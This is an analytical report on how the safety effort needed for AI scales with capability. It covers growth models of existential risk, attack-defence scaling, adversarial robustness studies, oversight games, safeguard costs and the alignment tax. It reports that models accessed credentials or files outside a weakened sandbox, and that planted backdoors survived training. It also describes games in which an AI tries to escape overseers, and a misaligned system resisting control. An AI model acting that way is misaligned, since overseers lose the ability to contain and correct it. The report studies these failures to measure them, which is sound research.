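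The argument also requires everything that affects the hazard rate to speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which protection improves on a fixed timetable, so that the hazard rate at time t is A/(1 + t)², where A is the level of technology. If A grows in proportion to the square root of 1 + t, the total hazard over all time is finite and civilisation may survive. If technology speeds up so that A grows in proportion to (1 + t)^1.5, the total is infinite and catastrophe is certain.

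Faster progress looks better when a planner adjusts x, because a society that grows richer faster is willing to make large sacrifices for safety sooner. In the simulation, γ is 1.5, technology improves by 2% a year and the hazard rate is about 0.1% a year today. The hazard rate rises for roughly another 25 years and then falls, eventually by 0.4% a year. The chance of long-run survival from today is about 65%, and leaping ten years ahead would raise it by about 0.7 percentage points. Most of the remaining risk comes after the peak, because a hazard rate falling by 0.4% a year takes about 170 years to halve.

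Transition risk adds the speed of progress, v, to the equation:

δ = δ̄ × A^α × v^ζ × x^β

Doubling the speed halves the time spent in any range of technology but multiplies the hazard rate by 2^ζ. If x stays the same, the total risk from the range is therefore multiplied by 2^(ζ − 1). If every new technology carries the same risk however quickly the next one follows, ζ is 1 and speed doesn't affect the total risk. The table compares the case where x stays the same with one where a planner who has already begun to sacrifice consumption responds to a brief acceleration, using β = 2 and γ = 1.5.

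| ζ | Cumulative hazard after doubling speed, x unchanged | With the planner's response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (state risk only) | 0.50 times as large | 0.50 times as large |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| 1.5 | 1.41 | 0.62 |

With the planner, faster progress lowers risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 in this example. This result depends on the assumption that one sacrifice protects against every experiment under way at the time, so running experiments together reduces the total sacrifice needed for safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say this assumption is reasonable for monitoring wastewater for new pathogens, but not for safety equipment that each laboratory must have. The same distinction separates safety research that developers can reuse from checks they have to repeat.

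A revised version, *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), concludes that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and may easily be high. It need not be as high as possible. For example, suppose that crossing a range of technology at today's speed carries a cumulative hazard of 0.02 from state risk and 0.08 from transition risk, with ζ = 2 and x unchanged. At v times today's speed, the total is 0.02/v + 0.08v. This is smallest at half of today's speed, where it is 0.08, compared with 0.10 at today's speed and 0.21 at a tenth of today's speed.

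2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter's commentary on the revision, concludes that caution should go into steering growth rather than slowing it. But it also quotes the revision's statement that faster growth increases transition risk when the hazard rate is strictly convex in the rate of experimentation (ζ > 1 in the equation above). In the example, it is therefore right to slow growth somewhat.

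### Hazards that grow slowly or level off

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider economies in which AI has taken over all work and the important decisions. They expect such an economy to grow as fast as its computing hardware, which has historically grown 20 to 30% a year. In some of their scenarios, people die out immediately after the takeover. In others, extinction comes later, for example when a chance event triggers a risk that has been growing in the background.

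At such growth rates, even a small power of consumption soon becomes very large, so it matters whether the hazard rate follows a power law. It might instead rise with the logarithm of consumption, or level off at a ceiling. The table is for an economy that grows tenfold every ten years, with a hazard rate that starts at 0.1% a year and no growth in safety. In the logarithmic case, each tenfold rise in consumption adds 0.1 percentage points to the hazard rate. In the ceiling case, the hazard rate climbs towards 0.5%, following the formula 0.5% × Y/(Y + 4), where Y is consumption and starts at 1.

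| Form of the hazard rate | Chance of surviving 100 years | 200 years | 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, ε = 0.1 | 68% | 1.4% | Practically zero |
| Logarithm of consumption | 55% | 11% | Practically zero |
| Ceiling of 0.5% a year | 63% | 38% | 0.7% |

A ceiling on the hazard rate buys time, but the economy still ends in catastrophe.

The logarithmic and ceiling forms imply much better odds of survival if safety grows too. Suppose safety reduces the hazard rate as in Aschenbrenner's equation, with β = 0.3. Under the logarithmic form, κ starts at 1.45 but drops to 0.13 after ten tenfold rises in consumption. Under the ceiling form, the requirement levels off at a fixed threshold. A society that kept safety growing as fast as consumption would therefore have a better than 93% chance of surviving indefinitely under either form. The same policy would fail under a power law with κ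 above 1.

Growiec and Prettner find that a planner with realistic risk aversion would pay a great deal to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, and might refuse to develop the AI if that risk couldn't be brought to zero. A planner might accept a substantial risk for the chance of enormous wealth only if they believed the benefits of consumption could grow without limit, and even then they would pay a large amount for safety.

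### Applying the models to AI

The formula κ = ε/β carries over to AI, with capability in place of consumption. The upper limit of 1 + q is harder to transfer, because it arises from a growing human population having to consume something, and AI workers could produce safety without adding to consumption. Whether that helps depends on how much danger the AI workers create.

The shift towards safety as people grow richer may be much too slow. If consumption grows by 2% a year, it rises by 3% in 18 months, the length of a rapid AI takeoff in one of Gan's scenarios. In the example above, the value of a year of life would then rise only from 4 to 4.09 years' consumption. Gan's model of how an AI lab divides its compute leaves out this effect of growing wealth and assumes that danger ends with the takeoff. Under these assumptions, the best amount of safety compute in the main case falls over time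 relative to the compute that serves customers. The shift may also come too late. Growiec and Prettner assume that people can no longer correct the AI systems after a takeover, so a society that would willingly pay for safety once it was rich would have to pay before the takeover, even if it was not yet rich.

The assumption that a planner sets policy is the hardest to accept. In a comment on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum thread about Aschenbrenner's draft, Buck quotes Carl Shulman's complaint that the paper treats policy on existential risk as "a global collective utility-maximizing decision". Competing companies and countries don't decide that way, since each gets the benefit of its own faster progress but shares the danger with everyone else. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad enough policy could overturn their results. They also say their argument isn't a reason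 to oppose regulating risky technology, because faster growth lowers risk partly by bringing strict regulation sooner.

Their conclusion about speed applies to technology as a whole. Accelerating AI capability alone is closer to their counterexample, in which protection develops at a pace independent of technology. It would resemble balanced growth only if safety research sped up as well. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, applies the distinction between state and transition risk to AI developers, and notes that nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces the hazard rate.

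The growth models don't fill that gap, because their authors chose the exponents. Aschenbrenner's 0.4 and 0.3 are illustrative, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner set α and β partly to make the rise and fall of the hazard rate easy to see on a chart. Raising α from 1 to 1.5 in their simulation would halve the speed at which the hazard rate eventually falls. If the hazard rate's peak stayed the same, the chance of long-run survival would drop from about 65% to a little over 40%.

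## How do attack and defence scale as both sides invest more?

Computer security offers better evidence than the growth models, because researchers can measure attackers' and defenders' effort and count how often attacks succeed. Some AI safety work is itself security work, such as stopping people from tricking a model into helping with a crime.

Scholars of war often express the balance between attack and defence as a ratio. If an attacker must spend $3 million to defeat a defence that cost $1 million, the balance is 3 to 1. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, point out that this treats the ratio as constant, so that defeating a $2 million defence must take $6 million. They instead let the balance depend on how much both sides invest. In their models of invasions and cyberattacks, growing investment on both sides first helps the attacker and later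 the defender. They call this OD-scaling, for offensive-then-defensive.

### An invasion and a search for flaws

In a simple example, an army can attack a border at any of ten points. The defender doesn't know which one the attacker will choose, so it spreads its troops evenly. To break through at a point, the attacker needs more than twice as many troops there as the defender has. Either side can usefully place only a limited number of troops at one point, and we count that number as one unit.

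If each side has one unit, the attacker sends all of it to one point, where the defender has only a tenth of a unit. Overcoming that defence uses up 0.2 units, so 0.8 get through. The amount that gets through rises to 1.2 units when each side has two or three, falls back to 0.8 at four, and reaches zero at five. With five units, the defender has half a unit at every point, which is enough to stop the one unit that the attacker can send to any point.

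Garfinkel and Dafoe illustrate this with the Normandy landings of 1944. Allied deception forced Germany to spread its troops across many plausible landing sites. If both armies had been much larger, Germany might have comfortably defended every site. If both had been much smaller, the Allies might not have landed enough troops to achieve their aims.

The software model concerns zero-days, flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender doesn't. Suppose a system contains 1,000 flaws. Each unit of effort finds one of them at random, and the defender fixes every flaw it finds. If the attacker spends A units and the defender spends D, with neither above 1,000, the attacker can expect to hold

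A × (1 − D/1,000)

zero-days. With 100 units of effort on each side, that is 90. With 500 it is 250, with 900 it is back to 90, and with 1,000 it is zero. At low levels of effort the two sides rarely find the same flaws, so the defender's work hardly hinders the attacker. At high levels the attacker has few flaws left to find that the defender has missed.

Both models assume that full coverage of a weak point stops attacks there, and that the defender can eventually cover every weak point. Garfinkel and Dafoe think the second assumption probably fails for a warship defending itself against missiles, because its interceptors would get in one another's way long before there were enough of them to form a complete barrier. In a simple model, each interceptor has a 50% chance of stopping the missile it is aimed at, and every missile that gets past hits the ship. If the ship always fires three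 interceptors at each missile, one missile in eight gets through, so doubling both missiles and interceptors doubles the hits, and more investment on both sides always helps the attacker.

### From a ratio to a requirement

Let k be the number of units of defence it takes to offset one unit of attack, when the aim is to hold the attacker's expected success at a chosen level. If attack effort grows in step with capability effort, and both use the same unit, then

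R(C) = k × C

If k is constant, the requirement is proportional to capability. If k rises by e percent whenever C rises by one percent, then κ = 1 + e, so the requirement grows faster than capability. If k is proportional to 1/C, the requirement is a fixed threshold.

The table applies this to the two models that are easiest to compare. The defender allows the attacker an average of one zero-day in the software model and one hit in the missile model.

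| Units of attack | Software: defence required | Software: k | Missiles: defence required | Missiles: k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 875 | 109 | 24 | 3 |
| 64 | 984 | 15 | 384 | 6 |
| 512 | 998 | 1.9 | 4,608 | 9 |

In the missile model, κ is about 1.3 between the first two rows and 1.2 between the last two. It stays above 1 but approaches it, because k grows only with the logarithm of the number of missiles. So the requirement can grow faster than capability but much more slowly than the square of capability.

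In the software model the requirement levels off, since there are only 1,000 flaws to find. It grows faster than attack effort only at the very beginning, until the defender has to find half of the flaws. The requirement also levels off in the invasion model, where preventing any breakthrough takes five units of defence for each unit of attack until the attacker has one unit, and five units in total after that.

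The point where the curve levels off depends on how efficiently defenders search. If they keep rediscovering the same flaws, they need about 6,900 units of effort, instead of 1,000, to get down to one remaining flaw. Garfinkel and Dafoe find that these diminishing returns don't overturn the basic pattern.

A more important assumption is that nobody adds new flaws. If developers write new code in proportion to capability effort, with as many flaws per line as before, the number of flaws grows at the same rate. Required safety effort then grows roughly in proportion to capability effort, even though the number of flaws is finite at any given moment.

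In these models, better tools have the same effect as more spending, so AI that makes both sides ten times better at finding flaws is equivalent to both investing ten times as much. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect this to help attackers at first and defenders later, though they add that similar tools may find similar flaws. If they do, the defender will more often have fixed a flaw before the attacker can use it.

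### How robust are language models?

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), Howe, McKenzie and colleagues measured both attack and defence. They used two families of open models, Pythia and Qwen2.5, ranging from 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. Most of the tasks were simple classifications, such as deciding whether an email is spam. The attacks were automatic searches for text that would make a model change a correct answer, and the researchers measured how often these attacks succeeded.

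Increasing model size alone did not reliably protect against the attack. When Pythia models classified film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On the spam task, however, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million, and on another task size made no difference.

Adversarial training, in which developers train a model on attacks that have fooled it, worked much better. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more total computing power.

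Howe and colleagues estimated how much compute an attacker needed to succeed 2% of the time against models with different amounts of adversarial training. At every model size, doubling the defender's compute less than doubled the compute the attacker needed. In the notation above, k rises with the scale of the attack. For example, if the compute an attacker needs grows as defence compute to the power of 0.8, the defender needs 2.4 times as much compute to offset a doubling of the attacker's.

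But the attacker's advantage shrank as models got larger. Howe and colleagues suggest that, if this trend continues, large enough models could take more compute to attack than to defend.

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* reanalysed the same public data and found that the compute needed to bring attack success below 10% grows as model size to the power of 0.60, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78. The Pythia models were all trained on the same text, so their training compute was roughly proportional to their size. If we use training compute as the measure of capability effort, κ is about 0.6, and a tenfold increase in capability effort requires only about four times as much adversarial training.

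These two results are compatible, since one concerns stronger attackers and the other concerns larger models. Both may happen at once. Suppose that model size rises tenfold, that the two effects multiply, and that the exponent of 0.8 applies. If the larger models attract twice as much attack effort, beyond the increase that their size alone requires, the defence requirement rises about 9.5-fold, almost in proportion to model size. If they attract ten times as much, it rises about 70-fold, as if κ were 1.85. So even with a precise measurement of robustness, we can't determine κ without forecasting how hard people will try to break the models.

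The defence also has to work against attacks that developers didn't train on. In the experiments by Howe and colleagues, larger models resisted a slightly modified attack better than smaller ones, but no model reliably resisted a more heavily modified one. Defence compute provided even less protection against unfamiliar attacks.

### More time to think

Developers can also use more compute while a model is in use, by letting it reason for longer before it answers. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested this on OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, without adversarial training for the tasks. On tasks with a clear right answer, such as arithmetic, most attacks succeeded less often as the models reasoned for longer, and in many cases the success rate fell towards zero.

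They also had 40 people try to make o1-preview break its content rules, without telling them how much reasoning the model was doing. At the lowest of five reasoning levels, a successful attack took an average of 11.0 attempts, and at the highest it took 22.6. The three levels in between were all close to 16. Since the levels are settings rather than amounts of compute, these figures don't give an exponent. Each average is also based on only 20 successful attacks.

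Longer reasoning helped much less with requests where people disagreed about whether an answer broke the rules. Zaremba and colleagues compare the model to a judge, who can apply a clear law more reliably with more time but can't fix an unclear one. Writing better rules is a separate job, and much of it may only need doing once, whereas the compute used for extra reasoning grows with the number of queries.

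Later work has found limits to this result. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found the same benefit in smaller open models, but when attackers could read the model's reasoning, extra compute made the models less robust. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra reasoning helps most when models are already robust. If so, it complements adversarial training but can't replace it.

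In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) calculated how much compute different attacks needed to succeed half the time against Qwen2.5 models. Between the smallest model and one about 15 times larger, the compute needed for the most compute-intensive kind of attack rose 20-fold. Much of that increase came from running a larger model at every step. The compute needed for the least intensive kind rose only 2.8-fold, and within ten attempts that kind of attack still succeeded 94% of the time against the larger model, compared with 99% against the smaller one.

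An attacker who can choose will use the method that takes the fewest resources, so the average across methods is a poor guide to safety. Similarly, strengthening the defender's best-protected point achieves little while another is open.

Ehghaghi and colleagues also found that more training doesn't always make a model better protected. In one family of models, the attack that needed the fewest resources succeeded 50% of the time after the first stage of training that followed pretraining and 90% after the last, so later training had undone some of the earlier protection. If this is common, the S that counts towards the requirement can fall even while total spending on a model rises.

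### Software flaws in 2026

Software security provides a much larger but uncontrolled test. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the number of vulnerabilities recorded in 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November. In *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026), the technology site Clubic reports that the security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Clubic also reports that the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

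If the share of flaws that are exploited stays constant, the number exploited grows with the total. At 1.4%, 100,000 flaws would mean about 1,400 exploited ones, roughly twice as many as the same share of the 2025 total. In July, VulnCheck put the share for AI-discovered flaws at about 1% (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*). A VulnCheck researcher concluded that, for now, AI was helping people find flaws more than exploit them.

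Google's figures also show exploitation rising. Greig (2026), in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month as AI fuels exploitation*, reports that monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Google counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly rate rose by about two thirds. These exploitation counts are much smaller than VulnCheck's percentage implies, so the two organisations evidently count different things.

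The simple software model assumes that a defender fixes a flaw as soon as it finds it, but in practice fixes can lag far behind. VulnCheck's critical review of Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers, so about 4% were fixed (*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026). This percentage may understate progress, because maintainers need time to deal with recent reports, but it suggests that the bottleneck is now fixing flaws rather than finding them.

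Finding a flaw without fixing it can help attackers. Google's researchers attribute the rise in exploitation mainly to attackers quickly using serious flaws that are already public, not to a large number of new zero-days. They think attackers may be using AI to compare versions of a program and study its patches. A published fix protects only the users who install it, and attackers can study it to learn how to target those who haven't.

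These figures fit a proportional requirement best, at least for now, because each additional flaw needs its own fix and the exploited share has not fallen. Disclosures doubled within eight months, which doesn't look like the flat part of the software model, where defenders have found nearly everything and new discoveries become rare.

This is weak evidence, though, because the counts measure neither attack effort nor defence effort. Disclosures can double because AI has made searching easier, because more people are searching, or because there is more software to search. The requirement might still level off later if AI learns to fix flaws as easily as it finds them and developers add new ones more slowly.

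Overlap between searches would be more informative than the total number of discoveries. If two teams search independently and find A and D flaws, the model predicts about A × D/N in common, where N is the size of the stock. Two teams that each find 100 flaws and share 20 of them would therefore estimate a stock of about 500. If they share only one, the estimate is 10,000. Teams that use similar AI tools would find more of the same flaws, which would make the stock look smaller than it is. Still, a steady rise in overlap among teams with different tools would suggest that defenders were approaching the flat part of the curve.

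### When there is no attacker, or the AI is the attacker

In all these examples, somebody outside the system wants the defence to fail, which isn't true of much of alignment. When a model gives false answers or flatters its users, there may be no opponent looking for a new gap each time developers close an old one. The safety effort required then depends on how the model's own faults change as it grows.

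*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* measured several such faults in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The training compute needed to correct false answers hardly changed with model size (the exponent was −0.05). For risky inclinations that models expressed in choices between two answers, the exponent was 0.48. For sycophancy it was 0.89, but this estimate is too uncertain to show whether the true value is below 1. The first two results are encouraging, but the exponents rose towards 1 among the larger models.

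The researchers also planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. When they knew the trigger, 128 to 256 training examples were enough to remove the behaviour. When they trained without knowing it, the backdoor survived at four of the five model sizes. Knowing the trigger mattered most, and a curve that counts only effort cannot represent that knowledge.

The analogy is weakest when the system people are trying to secure is itself the opponent and is more capable than they are. A criminal may not attack a better model any harder than the last one. But if a misaligned system resists control, every improvement in its capability also strengthens the attack, so attack effort rises with C whether or not anyone decides to invest in it.

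The defender may also never cover every weak point, because that requires knowing them all, and Yudkowsky argues that a smarter system will consider options that people never would. People might close all 1,000 of the gaps they can think of while the system uses one they missed. If the number of gaps a system can find grows with its capability, the required safety effort keeps growing instead of levelling off. If developers rely on AI to find and fix flaws, a misaligned system could also be working on both attack and defence, and some of the effort they count as defence would then protect nothing.

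But developers also have advantages that no general has. They can examine the AI's internal workings, retrain it, test it thousands of times and switch it off. Experiments on oversight are needed to measure how well they can do this when the AI is stronger than its overseers. Developers can also decide how capable an AI to build.

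## Do oversight and safety measures cost more for stronger models?

Developers plan to have AI models they trust supervise stronger ones they don't, so they need to know how quickly supervision fails as the difference in ability grows. Researchers have measured this in games between models, and have measured how much safety measures add to computation or reduce performance. These results bear directly on κ because they relate effort to capability. Researchers have also measured how often models misbehave with safety measures in place, but these rates don't bear directly on κ because they depend on both how dangerous a model is and how much work went into making it safe.

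### A weaker model supervising a stronger one

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to catch or contain an opponent. The models played both roles, and their win rates gave each of them two ratings on the Elo scale used in chess, one as overseer and one as opponent. If the overseer's rating is E_G and the opponent's is E_H, the overseer wins with probability

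1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

An overseer 400 points behind therefore wins about 9% of the time.

Engels and colleagues then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They expected a curve with three parts. Below some level of general ability, a model can't play the game at all, so small improvements make no difference. Above that level, skill at the game rises in a straight line. It flattens once there is nothing left to learn, as in noughts and crosses. Models playing a simple counting game with a known winning strategy roughly followed this curve. In the four oversight games, the slope of the rising part varied a lot.

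| Game | The overseer's task | Who gains more as models improve | Oversight success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the one hidden opponent in a group | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | Overseer; debaters hardly improve | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice hidden behaviour in a program | Opponent | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | Overseer; the AI hardly improves | 9.4% |

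The success rates are calculated from the fitted lines, not by counting games won at that gap. Debate's 51.7% is barely better than the 50% a judge would get by guessing, so debate is less of an exception than it seems.

The low rates also have different causes. In Wargames, the AI did about as well regardless of its general ability, so the 9.4% probably reflects how hard the game is for a weak overseer more than it reflects the gap. In Backdoor Code, stronger opponents won more often mainly because more of their altered programs worked. Among the programs that worked, those by stronger models were no harder to detect. The slope in that game therefore exaggerates how quickly detection fails.

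### How fast must the overseer improve?

Let m_G be the number of rating points an overseer gains from one point of general ability, and m_H the same for its opponent. When the opponent's general ability rises by one point, the overseer's must rise by m_H/m_G points to keep the same chance of winning. If every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points of general ability, the compute behind the overseer has to grow as a power of the compute behind the system it oversees, and the exponent is

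κ = m_H / m_G

On the fitted lines, this exponent is close to 0 in Debate and Wargames, below 1 in Mafia and above 1 in Backdoor Code. An exponent above 1 is worse for oversight than elsewhere, because an overseer that has to improve faster than the system will eventually have to be more capable than it. Developers want oversight because they don't yet trust a model that capable.

They could also cross a large gap in steps, with each model overseeing one slightly stronger than itself and then handing over to it. Engels and colleagues calculate the chance that every step succeeds. With both slopes equal to 1, the overseer's disadvantage at each of n steps is

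G/n − A

where G is the whole gap in general ability and A is the overseer's advantage over an opponent exactly as able as itself. In one of their examples, G is 500 and A is 200. A single step then leaves the overseer 300 points behind, with a 15% chance of success. Two steps raise the chance only to 18%, and three lower it again. If G is 1,300 and A is 1,000, a single step has the same 15% chance, but seven steps have a 94% chance. So working in steps helps enormously when overseers easily beat their equals and hardly at all when they don't.

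This quantifies the hope that people only have to align one system, which then aligns its successor. It is less optimistic than Redwood's version because it assumes that overseers don't correct earlier mistakes and that one failed step makes the whole chain fail. It also assumes that steps succeed or fail independently.

The experiments are simple. The opponents deceived because a prompt told them to, and escaping in a game is very different from escaping in reality. Oversight also involves more than catching misbehaviour as it happens. In *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues divide it into auditing models before deployment, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards, and the four games have no equivalent of incident investigation.

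*The Oversight Gap* (2026) raises doubts about whether a lack of ability is what limits overseers. It tested nine language models as safety monitors on a task that a 20-line program can do perfectly. The models were right about 61% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Individual models fell 30 to 49 percentage points short of perfect, and the more capable ones did not do noticeably better. When seven of the models were given a procedure to follow, their average rose from 59% to 84%.

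If this is typical, much of the work of improving monitors is finding out what they should look for. People have to do that only once for each kind of failure, so the effort required is closer to fixed than to growing with every model. But a test of nine models could detect only a large effect of capability. The test also varied the monitor's ability, not the gap between the monitor and the system it watches, so it doesn't contradict the curves Engels and colleagues found.

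*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) introduces a method for overseeing agents that act over many steps. The method has formal guarantees, and developers can apply it at deployment without retraining the model. It improves oversight at a given level of capability, but the paper does not show how the effort required changes as capability increases.

### What a safeguard costs to run

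The computation a safeguard needs can fall sharply while the models it protects get stronger. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes smaller models that Anthropic trained to read requests and answers and block those that could help someone make, for example, chemical or biological weapons. They added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the protected model and made it refuse an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations.

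A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared that design with three successors. Testers tried to break each system, and a weakness counted as serious if one method got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

| Design | Computation, relative to the first | Serious weaknesses per million attempts | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
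| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| A cheap classifier first, a better one if needed | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| A probe first, a better classifier if needed | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Reading the request and the answer together made serious weaknesses rarer but took 50% more computation. The later designs save computation by giving most traffic only a quick check. In the last design, this check is a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the protected model has already computed while writing its answer. The probe adds almost no computation, and it passes about 5.5% of traffic to the more compute-intensive classifier.

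If the first design in the table costs as much to run as the 2025 system did, the last one adds only about 0.8% to the cost of running the model. The fall in refusals is harder to judge because it depends on the baseline. Refusals fall almost eightfold from the 0.38% in 2025, but only by about a third from the rebuilt version in the table.

The gain in protection is less certain than the saving. Testers found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts on the last design. At the first design's rate, they would have found about four on average, with a 12% chance of finding one or none. The designs also protected different models, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.5.

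Most of this saving came from research, which developers can reuse, so the case resembles the hybrid form A + b × C, with research lowering b from about 24% to about 1%. The compute a probe needs also grows more slowly than that of the model it reads. The probe's compute is proportional to the number of layers times their width, whereas the model's is roughly proportional to the number of layers times the width squared. If layers and width grow together, a model ten times larger needs a probe 4.6 times larger, which corresponds to κ = 0.67. The separate classifier needn't grow, as long as a small model can still recognise a dangerous answer from a much stronger one.

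However, new capabilities can raise safety overhead again. OpenAI needed about 20% extra computation to monitor Astra, close to the initial overhead of Anthropic's classifiers. Anthropic set a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model was better at hacking, accepting that this would block some harmless uses. The next version blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026), and Anthropic says the safeguards are as strong as before. If this pattern repeats, overhead would jump with new capabilities and decline after each jump.

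### What safety training costs in performance

Safety training can also make a model worse at other things, which is the alignment tax in Christiano's original sense. Early results suggested that this tax is smaller for larger models. In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this kind of training lowered small models' scores on many benchmarks, but not those of models with 13 or 52 billion parameters.

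Those models are now very old, and later results depend more on the task and the training method. *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) reviews several of these results. Safety training harms reasoning more than other abilities. One newer method avoids changing the parts of a model's internal representations that its other abilities use. It lowers scores by less than 1% on most benchmarks, but by up to 2.67% in mathematics and coding.

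Young also proposes a theory of when size should help. At each layer, a model represents a text as a list of d numbers, or a point in d-dimensional space. The theory assumes that safety and each capability correspond to directions in this space. Safety training moves the model's representations along the safety direction. This doesn't affect a capability whose direction is at right angles to the safety direction, but if the two directions coincide, the capability changes as much as safety does.

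The tax rate, τ, is the square of the cosine of the angle between the safety direction and the space that the capabilities span. If B is the furthest that training may move the representations, the most safety a developer can gain at no cost to capability is

B × √(1 − τ)

At an angle of 60°, τ is 0.25 and the developer still gets 87% of the maximum gain. At 84°, τ is 0.01 and the developer gets more than 99%.

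Young then splits the rate into two parts. Leaving out smaller terms,

τ = τ₀ + m/d

τ₀ comes from overlap in the data themselves, and no increase in size removes it. Persuasive writing may be a case of this, because a writer who can anticipate a reader's objections can also use that skill to manipulate. The other part comes from m capabilities that have nothing to do with safety but overlap with it by accident, because the model has to fit a great many features into d dimensions.

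If τ₀ is 0.05 and m is 400, τ is 0.15 with 4,000 dimensions and 0.06 with 40,000. But if m, the number of these capabilities, also grows tenfold, τ stays at 0.15. Young predicts that as models grow, the tax will shrink for arithmetic and translation but level off for persuasive writing and chemistry. Measuring the tax on each task in a family of models of different sizes would test this, but Young leaves that to future work.

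The theory depends heavily on its linear assumptions. If a model encodes safety in a more complicated way than as a direction, the angles no longer describe the whole trade-off. The results hold only for small changes to a model and for its average behaviour. Young expects the tax to be higher when safety has to withstand deliberate attacks. The theory also takes the safety direction as given, so the tax could be very low even when a developer is moving a model towards the wrong target.

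τ is an angle, not an amount of effort, so it doesn't give a value for κ. But neither part of the tax grows with model size unless the number of accidental overlaps grows faster than the number of dimensions. This casts doubt on the idea that safety must reduce performance more in larger models.

### Paying only where failure would be catastrophic

If a safeguard multiplies the cost of a task by M and applies to a fraction f of tasks, it raises the total cost by f × (M − 1) times the original total. This increase can be small even when M is very large, if f is small enough. The usual objection to expensive safeguards, that a company that pays for them will lose customers to one that doesn't, assumes that every task bears the cost.

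For a hundred times the normal price, a developer could have several models check each step, or use a model that it has vetted unusually thoroughly and designed to be easy to inspect. Some tasks clearly deserve this, such as training and deploying a frontier model. If developers offered the safer service at a high price, customers would probably choose it for much of their most important work. Companies could also reorganise work so that only a few trusted agents handle the dangerous part. Many already handle money this way, letting a few trusted employees use the company's bank account and requiring everyone else to send them requests. For the most sensitive decisions, such as some in AI development, governments could require agents they have approved.

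Anthropic's later classifiers use the same idea on a small scale, running a compute-heavy check on only one request in eighteen. The main weakness of this approach is that it relies on a lighter check to select those requests. If the lighter check misses 5% of the dangerous tasks, those tasks never get the heavier check, however much compute goes into the other 95%.

The fraction f may also grow as people trust more capable systems with more important work. If safeguards multiply the cost of a task by 100, raising f from 0.1% to 1% means they add 99% to the total cost instead of 10%. If f grows as the square root of capability effort and the number of tasks grows in proportion to capability effort, κ for the expensive tier is 1.5. Selective safeguards therefore require much less safety effort at first, but that effort stays small only if developers can keep dangerous work from becoming a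 larger share of tasks.

### Better behaviour from a stronger model

In one of Anthropic's 2026 tests, models worked in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for Mythos 5.2 and 3.3% for Opus 5.5. Capability rose at the same time. METR (2026), an organisation that tests frontier models, judged Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. Fable 5.1 is newer than Mythos 5, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards.

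A stronger model misbehaved a twelfth as often, which is good news, but κ can't be inferred from that alone. Suppose misbehaviour falls whenever S/C^κ rises, and that capability effort C doubled between the two versions. If safety effort S grew tenfold, κ could be anything below 3.3. If S grew by only 20%, κ must be below 0.26. The safety effort required could therefore be rising steeply while Anthropic's safety work grows even faster, or it could hardly be rising at all. Telling these apart requires knowing how much safety effort went into each version.

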